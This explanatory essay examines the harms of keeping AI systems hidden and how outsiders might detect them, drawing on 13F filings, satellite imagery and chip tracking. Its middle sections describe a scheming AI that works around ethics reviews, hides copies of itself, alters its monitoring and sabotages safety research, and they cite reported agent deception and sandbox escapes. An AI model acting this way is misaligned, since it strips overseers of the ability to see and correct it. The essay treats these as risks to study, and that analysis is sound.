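Hiding an AI system can add harm in four ways: mistakes last longer, organisations share a weakness nobody sees, a small group gains power unopposed, and a misaligned system (one pursuing aims its owners did not intend) acts where few people are watching.

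### Mistakes that few people can catch

If an owner sets up a system wrongly and the few people with access don't notice, everyone who relies on the system keeps acting on its output. Outsiders who could see the system might prevent this by spotting the mistake the insiders missed.

Suppose each person who examines a system has a 1% chance of noticing a certain flaw. If 30 people look, the chance that they all miss it is 0.99^30, or 74%. If 300 people look, it is 5%. This assumes that they search independently. Colleagues tend to share the same tests and assumptions, so 270 outsiders would probably help more than 270 extra employees.

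Even a company that publishes a lot about its safeguards can overlook a fault for a long time. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed the gap earlier and had to revise its past risk estimate upward. An outside auditor might have found the gap sooner, but disclosing it publicly while it was still open would have been reckless.

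The mechanism is plausible in all three fields and most plausible in intelligence, where an agency may get no feedback on its mistakes. Outsiders could not criticise how the NSA had trained SKYNET until the slides leaked. Anyone with commercial satellite images could have corrected the database entry for the school in Minab if they had known about it.

A trading firm that misprices shares loses money and soon looks for the fault, but it has less reason to look for a mistake that costs only its customers. Human trials will usually expose a drug that doesn't work, but they can't show that a model wrongly rejected a good one.

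### Weaknesses that several organisations share

Firms that keep their systems secret from each other may all have bought the same model or trained on the same data without knowing it. The firms and their regulator then plan for one firm failing at a time. When something happens that the shared model handles badly, they all fail at once. Someone who could compare their systems beforehand would see the problem, but no single firm can see it, however careful it is.

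Sharing a model can make simultaneous failures far more common. Suppose each of four market makers has a 1% chance of having to stop trading on any given day. If their failures are independent, all four stop on the same day once in 100 million days. If all four depend on the same model and it causes every failure, they stop together once in 100 days, or two or three times a year. A regulator who sees only that each firm stops on 1% of days might at first be unable to tell which is true.

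No known disaster in the three fields came from a hidden weakness of this kind, so the mechanism is an inference. It is most plausible in markets, where a few firms supply much of the trading and a failure can spread in seconds. The low correlations between AI-driven hedge funds are reassuring, but those funds hold only about 1% of the industry's assets.

In drug discovery the damage would be slower and harder to notice, because firms using similar models would drop the same good molecules for years. In intelligence, if two agencies ran the same commercial model over the same intercepts, the second agency's agreement would look like independent confirmation but add very little evidence.

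A regulator could prevent this without much publicity by keeping a confidential list of the models, suppliers and data that each firm depends on, and testing what would happen if one of them failed.

### Power without the usual resistance

Large projects normally need many people, some of whom may object. Google's employees could protest against the company's work on drone footage in 2018 only because they had learned about it. Their protest ended Google's involvement, though the Pentagon carried on with other suppliers. If a small group replaces most of its staff with AI and tells nobody, there are fewer insiders who might refuse to take part, and outsiders don't know there is anything to oppose.

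*AI Behind Closed Doors*, which Apollo Research published in April 2025, describes how this might happen at an AI company. The company sets off an intelligence explosion mostly through better software, so it doesn't need a conspicuous number of new chips. It ends up with a huge workforce of AI systems that can outcompete human businesses in almost any industry before regulators can respond. Governments come to depend on it for important work.

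In the worst version, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the newest system and begin, perhaps gradually, to use it for their own ends. Eventually they could move against an elected government, for example by hacking automated military systems or by exploiting secret loyalties they had built into the government's AI. To stop them, outsiders would have to learn what the system could do before the group was powerful enough to ignore them.

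The paper also estimates how much faster research might go. It assumes that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, so that a developer can get the same performance a year later with a third of the compute. It then supposes that AI researchers raise this to nine times a year. The time t needed for a normal year's progress is given by

9^t = 3, so t = 0.5

That is six months. The paper calls this tripling the rate of progress. Nine is three times three, but the company is fitting two normal years into one, which doubles the pace.

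The doubling was only an illustration when the paper came out, but it matches METR's later estimate for Anthropic, which Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the paper measured the efficiency of algorithms and METR measured what models can do, but the paper's assumption no longer looks far-fetched. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at the public models could have argued that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. The acceleration became clear only with the data on unreleased models.

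The later steps are still conjecture. Nobody has seen an AI workforce outcompete whole industries, and the idea that software alone could sustain an intelligence explosion rests on theoretical models.

There has been one small real case of a company holding unusual power in private. In February 2026 Anthropic had Mythos-class models, which could find serious flaws in almost all important software. Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Mythos* that the company could in theory have exploited those flaws itself but chose not to. Until Anthropic announced the model in April, most people depended on the company's restraint without knowing it.

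This mechanism is most plausible today in intelligence, of the three fields. A state can already arrest and bomb people, and if software lets 20 analysts do the work of 2,000, 1,980 fewer people might refuse an order or talk to a reporter. A secret trading model could make its owner rich enough to buy influence, but it gives the owner no direct control over anyone. The mechanism is least plausible in drug discovery, because a company has to bring its medicines to regulators and doctors before it gains much from them.

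### A misaligned system with few people watching

In the second scenario in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, the AI itself accumulates power. The scenario depends on scheming, which the paper defines as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. The table lists the steps and how well the evidence supports each one.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A company tells a model to improve AI research | Documented, at least for large parts of the work |
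| The model cuts training costs to a third, so the company gives it more freedom | The saving is invented for the example, but the temptation is realistic |
| Ethics reviews, lawyers and changes to its instructions slow the model down, and it works around them | Documented on a small scale, mostly in tests |
| Training rewards the successful workarounds, so that gaining resources and avoiding oversight become lasting goals | Hypothesis |
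| The model hides copies of itself, alters the monitoring and sabotages safety research | Conjecture |
| People find out when it is too late to regain control | Conjecture |

There is much better evidence for the early steps now than when Apollo published the paper. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff "heavily used" an unreleased model called Model 2 to write software, generate training data for other AI models and automate other engineering work. A June progress report from METR (2026) plots incidents by how deceptive an AI agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what the user wanted, for example by breaking out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it.

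These incidents don't show that any model has a lasting plan. The fourth step relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that a capable system may come to seek more resources and less interference, whatever its original task, because both make almost any ambitious goal easier to reach. This is plausible reasoning about future systems, and the paper presents it as a hypothesis.

Hiding makes the scenario more dangerous mainly at the third step. When millions of people use a model, some notice odd behaviour and complain. Far fewer people use an internal model, and the paper argues that developers have weaker commercial reasons to make it reliable. Staff may also use versions without the usual safeguards, including "helpful-only" models, which never refuse a request. The paper acknowledges that its account of what internal models have access to is speculative, because companies had published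 almost nothing about it.

Public release would help less than this suggests. A customer who asks a model for recipes will not discover what it does when it can edit the software that monitors it. To find out, outsiders would need to test it with similar permissions or see the records of what it did.

A model that only forecasts prices or ranks molecules can't hide copies of itself, so this mechanism hardly applies to the specialised systems in trading and drug discovery. It is more plausible for the general language-model agents that organisations in all three fields have started to use. Intelligence agencies are the most worrying case, because they can run such a model on classified networks where even its developer can't see what it does.

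### What METR saw inside Anthropic

There is now some evidence of how much outsiders miss. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August argues that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low. METR read the internal version, which contains material that Anthropic withheld from the public.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence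 suggested, based on examples the company had withheld from the public version.

So a reader of the public report would have reached about the same conclusion as METR, but would have trusted the monitoring too much. This will matter more as models improve, because people will be less able to rely on the models' limited abilities for protection. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes.

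The review was fairly light and based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions when Anthropic reviewed their text. But a company with a veto could block a review it disliked more, and the public might never hear of it.

For another review, in March, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had redacted from a public report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, which suggests that a private reviewer can get mistakes corrected.

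The most thorough review came in November, when METR also had extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, this time from the models of 15 July. But it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had concluded in August that they had not.

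In both autumn reviews, the hidden evidence weakened Anthropic's reasoning but did not overturn its conclusion. These reviews cover only one company, which invited the reviewers in, and companies that allow no outside review could be better or worse.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* combines several of these mechanisms into one argument. Its premises are roughly these:

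1. There is a good chance that someone will train AGI before 2030. Kokotajlo defines it as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.
2. The developer's leaders will keep it secret for months while they use it to build stronger systems.
3. Only a few dozen people will therefore check whether the AI is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials will decide which warnings to take seriously.
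4. Hurried and largely automated research will produce at least a few alignment failures in which the AI tries to stop people from noticing. Once such a system is very capable and has wide access, a single failure could be catastrophic.
5. Even if the AI is aligned, the small group will have unprecedented power and will be tempted to abuse it. For example, they might fear going on trial for earlier recklessness and ask the AI how to avoid it.
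6. Openness would not speed up the race much, because rivals are already going about as fast as they can, and the Chinese government will find out anyway.

The second premise has held up only partly. Anthropic announced Mythos before most people could use it and described Model 2 while it was still unreleased. But both disclosures were voluntary, and companies may become more secretive when their systems are more valuable.

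The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which has the least direct evidence. Kokotajlo compares AI development with SpaceX's Starship, which had kept blowing up even though its engineers could simulate it with well-understood physics. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a model will learn. The comparison supports the view that something will probably go wrong, but not that an AI will hide it, since rockets don't hide their faults. Kokotajlo also gives rough odds for different kinds of misalignment, but they add up to 95% and include a "Type 0" that his list never defines. He says he isn't confident in the overall argument.

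Kokotajlo thinks openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to studying the models and the arguments for their safety. In the earlier example, going from 30 people to 300 cut the chance of missing a flaw from 74% to 5%. Adding people helps when they can find the flaw by looking. If a system can hide a flaw from every known test, even 30,000 people may miss it, though a larger group is more likely to invent a better test.

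He would tell the public what the latest systems can do and let at least 10,000 outside researchers study them under heavy monitoring, while keeping the weights locked up so that terrorists couldn't get them.

### When secrecy protects people

Mythos is also the best recent case for holding a system back. If Anthropic had released it to everyone at once, criminals could have used it to break into software before anyone had fixed the flaws. In a reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei says the company first offered the model only to selected partners, for defence, and released such models generally in June, when it had stronger safeguards. He thinks the delay probably lost Anthropic a significant part of its several-month lead, but gave many companies time to secure their systems.

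The same reasoning applies to intelligence methods and to some drug-design models. Those models could also help someone design harmful substances, so their developers have good reason to control who uses them.

With Mythos, though, most of the protection came from restricting access. Anthropic could tell the public in April that the model existed and was dangerous, and still keep it from criminals. Security is therefore a strong argument for restricting access to a model or a method, but usually a much weaker one for hiding its existence.

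Publicity can also speed up a race. Kokotajlo used to believe this, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* mentions that companies might "cool" the race by telling each other less. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made a similar argument in defense of the company's redactions from METR's November assessment. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that giving others a roadmap for going faster would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

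Kokotajlo and McCandlish disagree less than it seems. Kokotajlo mainly wants companies to publish what their systems can do and why they think them safe, while McCandlish wants to protect the research methods. Competitors gain much less from learning that a rival is fast than from learning why it is fast. But information about capabilities and safety can't always be separated from the methods. METR relied on some of the redacted findings, so the public can't fully judge the danger without information that might increase it.

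Another reply is that most hidden systems are too narrow to cause a catastrophe. *AI Behind Closed Doors* largely supports this. It covers only highly advanced systems with broad abilities, because small, specialised ones are usually less likely to pose severe risks. One exception is a model that monitors other AI systems. The reply is a good answer to the fear that a price-forecasting model will seize power, but it doesn't address uncorrected mistakes, since even a wrong entry in an old database can kill people if nobody checks it.

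Finally, oversight can work without being public. Companies in other dangerous industries already need permission before they sell a product. In the United States, a company that wants to test-market a new chemical must first show the Environmental Protection Agency that it poses no unreasonable risk. The company must also stay within the maximum quantity and the maximum number of people exposed that it reported to the agency. Drug regulators likewise see far more information than the public does.

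AI companies have begun to accept something similar voluntarily. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. METR can publish its opinion, but it can't stop anyone from using a product, as the Environmental Protection Agency can.

A regulator with full access and the power to intervene could deal with shared weaknesses about as well as an informed public could, and catch many mistakes. Closed oversight is least reliable when the overseer belongs to the group that gains power, as the White House would in Kokotajlo's scenario. An intelligence agency and its supervisors may also serve the same government, and if that government is misusing the system, someone outside the government has to find out.

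## What evidence would reveal a hidden system?

Outsiders who suspect that someone is hiding a powerful AI system can rarely examine it, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, most of which has several possible explanations. A trading firm that reports huge profits may have an extraordinary model, or it may have been lucky, taken a risk that hasn't gone wrong yet, or lied about the profits.

A clue's value depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the clue is if the hidden system exists than if it doesn't. A clue that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and provides no evidence, however suspicious it looks. A guarded fence around a data centre is an example, since ordinary data centres have guarded fences too.

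### From a suspicion to a probability

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 trading firms secretly own an AI system far better than any public one. A firm with such a system has a 90% chance of exceptional returns, and a firm without one has a 2% chance. About 9 of the 10 firms with a system will then have exceptional returns, but so will about 200 of the 9,990 without one. The probability that a firm with exceptional returns owns a hidden system is therefore 9 in 209, or about 4%.

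The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.02 = 45, which is high, but the answer is still only 4% because so few firms had a system to begin with. Odds make it easier to add more clues:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999. Multiplying those odds by 45 gives 0.045, the same 4% probability. If the investigator then finds an independent clue with a likelihood ratio of 10, the odds rise to 0.45, a probability of about 31%.

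The second clue counts in full only if, among firms with exceptional returns, it is ten times more likely at those with a hidden system than at those without one. A huge order of AI chips might not meet this condition, because any rich firm can afford one. If the order is only twice as likely at a firm with a hidden system, it raises the probability of such a system from 4% to about 8%.

A search that finds nothing should lower the investigator's estimate. Suppose the investigator has reached a probability of 31% and then runs a search that would find 80% of hidden systems. If it finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.2, and the probability drops to about 8%. An investigator who counts clues but ignores failed searches can make almost any firm look as if it is hiding a system.

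All these numbers are invented, and people will disagree most about the starting probability. Someone who starts at 1 in 100,000 will still be below half a percent after taking into account the exceptional returns and the independent clue.

### Madoff and Medallion

Bernard Madoff, a New York financier, reported gains of roughly 1% a month to clients for many years, with hardly a losing month. Many clients attributed this to a brilliant secret method. In December 2008 he confessed to running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The trades on the clients' statements were fictitious.

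Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, warned the SEC about Madoff years before the fraud was exposed. He argued, among other things, that the strategy Madoff described would have needed more index options than existed. This was much better evidence than the returns, because even a very clever strategy needs somebody on the other side of each trade.

The Medallion fund, run by Renaissance Technologies, made about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman's count. Renaissance's founder, the mathematician Jim Simons, hired scientists to search price records for weak patterns. The fund borrowed heavily to enlarge its gains and stayed small enough that its own trades didn't greatly reduce those gains.

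The Medallion fund is a good example of a consequential hidden system because its methods included statistical learning and stayed secret for decades. But it earned most of its spectacular returns before deep learning became common. Such returns evidently don't require an AI system far ahead of its time.

Some firms without a hidden system earn exceptional returns through fraud or conventional skill. If 5% of firms without a hidden system earn such returns, rather than 2%, the likelihood ratio falls from 45 to 18, and exceptional returns alone raise the probability that a firm has a hidden system to less than 2%.

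### Inferring AI use from what funds hold

A fund's purchases can reveal more about its methods than its returns do. Large investment managers in the US have to file a 13F, a quarterly list of the US-listed shares they hold. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) used these filings to estimate how many hedge funds rely on generative AI. Chen, Sialm and Xu had to rely instead on what advisers disclosed and whom they hired.

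Sheng and colleagues reasoned that a fund is probably using ChatGPT or something like it if its trades match ChatGPT's assessments of companies more closely than the usual financial data would predict. They gave ChatGPT transcripts of earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss its results with investors, and asked 14 questions about each company, such as how it expected its revenue to change over the next quarter. ChatGPT answered each question with a score from −1 (a decrease) to 1 (an increase).

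Then, for each fund in each quarter, they ran two regressions. A regression finds the weights that best predict one quantity from several others. Here it predicts how much the fund changed its holding of each share:

1. change in holding = constant + weighted sum of 5 financial variables + error
2. change in holding = constant + weighted sum of 5 financial variables + weighted sum of 14 ChatGPT scores + error

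The five variables are the company's market value, its book value relative to that market value, its return on assets, its share's past return and the latest change in analysts' recommendations. Each regression has an R², the fraction of the variation in the fund's trades that it explains. The fund's reliance on generative AI is the added explanatory power:

reliance = R² of regression 2 − R² of regression 1

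Adding 14 variables practically always raises R², even if they are random numbers. To decide whether a fund had really adopted AI, Sheng and colleagues therefore used an F-test, which compares the rise with what chance would produce:

F = (rise in R² / 14) / ((1 − R² of regression 2) / (n − 20))

Here n is the number of shares in the regression, and 20 is the number of weights it has to estimate, including the constant. A fund counted as an adopter if chance would produce such a large F less than 1% of the time. Two invented funds show why this matters:

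| Shares in the regression | R² without ChatGPT | R² with ChatGPT | Average rise from 14 useless variables | F | F needed | Adopter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 2.9 | About 2.2 | Yes |
| 60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 1.1 | About 2.6 | No |

The second fund has the larger reliance, but chance explains nearly all of it.

Sheng and colleagues applied the method to 644 hedge fund companies from 2016 to 2024. Before 2021, about 3% of funds passed the test even though ChatGPT did not exist yet. The test lets through 1% by design, so they attributed the other 2% to funds whose strategies happened to resemble ChatGPT's scores. At the end of 2022, 23% passed, so they subtracted that 2% and estimated that 21% of funds had adopted generative AI. The estimate rose to over 40% in 2023 and nearly 60% in 2024.

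After the models behind ChatGPT became available, funds at the upper quartile of reliance also had risk-adjusted returns 2 to 4 percentage points a year higher than funds at the lower quartile. The difference was much larger among funds that had been hiring AI staff before ChatGPT came out, while asset managers without hedge funds showed no clear benefit. But Sheng and colleagues calculated these returns from the shares listed in the filings, so the figures aren't what the funds' investors earned.

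### Checking the method with a survey

In 2025 Sheng and colleagues asked hedge funds directly whether they used generative AI for investing. Of the funds in their sample, 33 answered, and another 12 from outside it brought the total to 45. The adoption rates among the 33 were close to the estimates from the filings:

| By the end of | Estimate from 13F filings | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2% | 6% |
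| 2022 | 21% | 21% |
| 2023 | Over 40% | 33% |
| 2024 | Nearly 60% | 63% |

The exact match in 2022 is partly luck, because the survey covered only 33 funds. Its 21% represents seven funds, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The funds that reported using generative AI also had significantly higher reliance scores, which is a better check on the method. So the method very probably detects something real, although funds willing to answer a survey may be less secretive than the rest.

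### What the filings miss

A 13F filing omits short positions, which are bets that a price will fall, as well as currencies and most bonds. It also shows only what a manager held at the end of the quarter. Shares bought and sold within the same second don't appear, so these filings can't reveal the fastest trading by XTX and Jane Street.

The method may also miss private models. Sheng and colleagues argue that their measure picks up other generative AI tools if those tools give signals like ChatGPT's. That is reasonable for the public tools most funds use, but around 15% of the funds in the survey had trained or fine-tuned their own models. A system far better than ChatGPT would be valuable because its signals often differed from ChatGPT's, and the more they differed, the less the 14 scores would explain the fund's trades. The method is therefore poor at finding an exceptional hidden system,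 though it is good at measuring how a well-known tool spreads.

Finance professor Amit Goyal (2025) raised several doubts about the measure when discussing an earlier version of *Generative AI and Asset Management* at a conference. Because adding any variable to a regression raises R², every fund appears to have relied on ChatGPT at least a little, even in 2016. Goyal suggested recording only whether each fund passed the F-test. The August 2025 version includes a test along these lines, which compares early adopters with other funds and gives similar results.

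Goyal also read the average reliance as 0.26% and thought it looked small. The paper gives 0.260, apparently as a fraction, which would be 26 percentage points. That would be only slightly more than the 23 points that useless variables alone add in the invented fund of 60 shares. The raw reliance score, unlike the F-test, doesn't correct for this.

Another objection is that the measure ignores direction. A fund that always did the opposite of what ChatGPT's scores suggested would still get a high reliance score. The August version reports that trades matching the AI's recommendations earned 2.57% a quarter, compared with 0.35% for other trades. This doesn't resolve the objection, because Sheng and colleagues inferred each recommendation from the fund's own trading pattern. A fund that consistently traded against ChatGPT's scores could therefore still appear to follow them.

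Goyal's most interesting doubt concerns the years before 2022. Good hedge funds were trying to predict share prices then, so if ChatGPT predicts those prices well from old information, the funds' trades should have resembled its scores long before it existed. Hardly any funds passed that test, and Goyal concluded that either ChatGPT or the hedge funds must have been bad at predicting prices.

Perhaps good managers made money in other ways. The low starting point also supports Sheng and colleagues' argument, because it makes the 2022 jump harder to explain without the new tool. But interest rates rose sharply that year, which may have changed how funds traded. Despite these doubts, Goyal believed the paper's central result.

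### Can satellites find a secret data centre?

A secret frontier model would need thousands of chips in a building with plenty of power and cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that cooling equipment makes large data centres easy to find, because the chillers are massive and usually stand outside.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well this works for smaller sites. It measures size in H100-equivalents, with one equal to the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Its satellite results come from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025.

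| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from above | Result with satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | Found every site above 10 MW |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Missed all four sites below 10 MW |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | No sites this small in the test |

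A good search of satellite images that finds nothing is strong evidence against an undisguised site above 10 MW, but almost no evidence about a 1 MW site. The exact boundary is uncertain because the 10 MW figure rests on this single open analysis, and a method that finds half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about one time in 16. Intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records are also better at revealing large sites than small ones. Only an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres in the world draw more than 10 MW, so investigators could check them individually. But millions of businesses use as much electricity as a site with 100 chips.

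These results are for sites that nobody tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could stay hidden if deliberately concealed, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes larger sites as hard to hide and possible to locate within days or weeks.

Someone could try to hide the chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a site with the power of 100,000 H100s. It would be feasible to power and cool the site, and its warm water would be hard to detect unless the sea was shallow and calm. But the builders would need large pressure vessels, which few shipyards can make, and one of the perhaps 20 to 30 ships able to lay the power cable. Satellites could observe much of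 this work.

Repairs would be an even bigger problem on the seabed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour, and its chips would be sealed in underwater capsules. Teague and colleagues think a state would be more likely to hide its chips underground or in a building disguised as an ordinary industrial site.

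### What a building doesn't reveal

Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what it is for. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), satellite images probably can't distinguish AI data centres from others. Even estimates of a site's power are rough. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI's researchers estimate cooling capacity from the number and diameter of a site's fans, but the true capacity can be twice or half their estimate.

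Satellite and aerial images are better for checking sites that people already know about. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives two examples. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete, but images from that month show that the foundations were unfinished. In Memphis, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after the public complained.

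In both cases somebody knew where to look. FAS considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch or following what happens inside a finished one. They would therefore be unlikely to reveal a company secretly training a model in one of its known data centres. They would also be unlikely to reveal most narrow systems, since a model that ranks molecules could run on the chips in one container.

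### Following the chips

Investigators can also start from chip sales. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had located the buildings for only 15%, though that search covered only the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest and leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

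Governments that cooperated could do much better. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay about a proposed deal between the US and China, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates such governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Under the same plan, the group thinks a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the US unambiguous evidence, according to a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*. That post stresses that the group remains very uncertain about covert projects. These figures assume audits and access to sales records, which journalists and voters don't have.

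Chip smuggling shows how much hardware the authorities can miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press reports covered fewer than 300,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling becomes public. Epoch AI assumed that between 10% and 80% does, with a median of 25%.

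Comparing separate records can expose a discrepancy. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is a good reason to ask questions, but it doesn't show where the processors went or how they were used. Similarly, a million untraced chips would make a secret AI project possible but wouldn't be evidence that one exists.

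### Ranking the traces

The table ranks types of trace by how much a good example of each would raise the odds that a particular hidden system exists. The order is a judgement, since nobody has measured these likelihood ratios.

| Trace | Strength | Ease of disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Court documents and sworn testimony | Very high | Hard once a judge orders disclosure, unless the judge seals the record |
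| Leaks and whistleblowers | Very high with authentic documents, moderate without | Hard once documents are out, but easy to deny one person's account |
| Procurement records | High for a purchase, low for how the buyer uses it | Easy in a classified budget, harder in an ordinary one |
| Accidents | Moderate, or high after a full investigation | Fairly easy, because the owner can blame staff or bad data |
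| Power use and satellite images | High for a large building, low for its purpose | Hard above about 10 MW, easy below |
| Chip purchases | Moderate for computing capacity, low for its purpose | Fairly easy through intermediaries |
| Hiring | Low | Easy, with vague advertisements or private recruiters |
| Patents and trial registers | Low for a single drug, high for a long run of successes | Hard to avoid, but easy to leave AI out |

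The strongest evidence, such as disclosures in court, is also the rarest. In 2024, Jane Street sued two former traders and their new employer, Millennium, accusing them of stealing a secret trading strategy. During a hearing, lawyers let slip that the strategy involved options in India, and the public learned that it had earned about $1 billion in a year. India's market regulator then looked into Jane Street's trading and in July 2025 accused the firm of manipulation, which it denied. The case shows how quickly a legal dispute can expose a secret strategy, whether or not this one used AI.

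Leaks vary much more in quality. The SKYNET slides included error rates that outsiders could recalculate, whereas what the public knows about Lavender comes largely from officers whose account the army disputes. A leak may also reveal less than it seems to. Poulson's *'Your AI is Your Rifle'* describes leaked material showing that somebody had pitched OpenAI's tools to the US military months earlier than previous reports suggested, but a sales pitch is weak evidence that the military was using them.

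Procurement records are relatively easy to check. In May 2024 the Pentagon announced a $480 million contract with Palantir for the Maven Smart System. The supplier and price were therefore public almost two years before the war with Iran, but not which targets Maven would help select. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining records from suppliers of cooling and electrical equipment with social media posts and inspections.

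An accident can force an owner to explain a system that nobody had asked about. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders and lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The regulator later described the faulty code in detail. But a model that makes slightly poor decisions every day may never cause an event large enough to prompt an investigation.

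Hiring is weak evidence of a hidden system because so many organisations now look for AI staff. It is stronger evidence when a company recruits people with a rare combination of skills, or when well-known researchers stop publishing and won't say where they work. Even then, the project they are working on may fail.

### What would persuade a sceptic?

In markets, a sceptic should want regulators' records that identify who placed each order. If one owner had made steady profits over millions of trades, and neither speed nor known patterns explained them, luck would no longer be a serious possibility. The best evidence that a model was responsible would be internal logs from periods when the firm had switched it off, especially at randomly chosen times. Sworn testimony about how the firm chose its trades would also help.

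A hidden system that earned $100 billion a year would take much of that money from competitors, so healthy profits at every other firm would be evidence against its existence. Several of the largest firms reported record revenues in 2026, which makes such a system unlikely. However, a system that earned a few hundred million could easily go unnoticed.

For drug discovery, the most convincing public evidence would be a long run of phase 2 successes. Suppose a company put 20 drugs through phase 2 and 16 succeeded. At the usual success rate of about 40%, the chance of doing at least that well is roughly 1 in 3,000. If a hidden system had raised the true rate to 80%, the chance would be 63%. The likelihood ratio is about 2,000, which would raise the probability that such a system exists from 1 in 1,000 to about two in three.

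Such a run could still come from excellent biologists, so a sceptic should also ask for predictions the company made before the trials. The company could keep them secret during the trials by publishing only a hash, a short code that anyone can compute from a file and that changes if the file does. It would release the file afterwards so that outsiders could check it against the hash. The original rankings, including the molecules the company rejected, would show whether its chemists had followed the model. If the drugs on a company's complete list of AI selections failed in phase 2 as often as everyone else's, that would count against a hidden breakthrough.

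In intelligence, authentic documents that name a system, describe its data and record what officials did with its output should persuade almost anyone. Two witnesses with direct access could be almost as convincing if neither got the story from the other and a contract or budget entry supported their accounts. An inspector from outside the agency could settle the matter by running old cases through the system and comparing the results with the decisions people made.

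The best evidence against a hidden system would be internal papers showing that staff in the office most likely to have it still did the work by older methods. The GCHQ researcher's 2011 remark that highly accurate models had made surprisingly little difference at the agency is evidence of this kind. It counts against GCHQ having a large secret lead in machine learning at the time, but it tells us little about later years or other agencies.

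## Which disclosure rules reach these systems, and where do they stop?

Companies have to report trades, drug trials and accidents to regulators, so government files already contain some of the best evidence about hidden AI systems. But lawmakers wrote most of these rules for trades and medicines, not for AI, so a regulator can have a complete record of what a system did without knowing it was AI.

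### Naming the algorithm behind a trade

Under Article 26 of the EU's market rules, an investment firm must report every trade to its national regulator by the end of the next working day. The firm must identify the people and algorithms responsible for the investment decision and for carrying it out. The rule also covers trades made away from an exchange, such as XTX's direct trades with clients in European shares.

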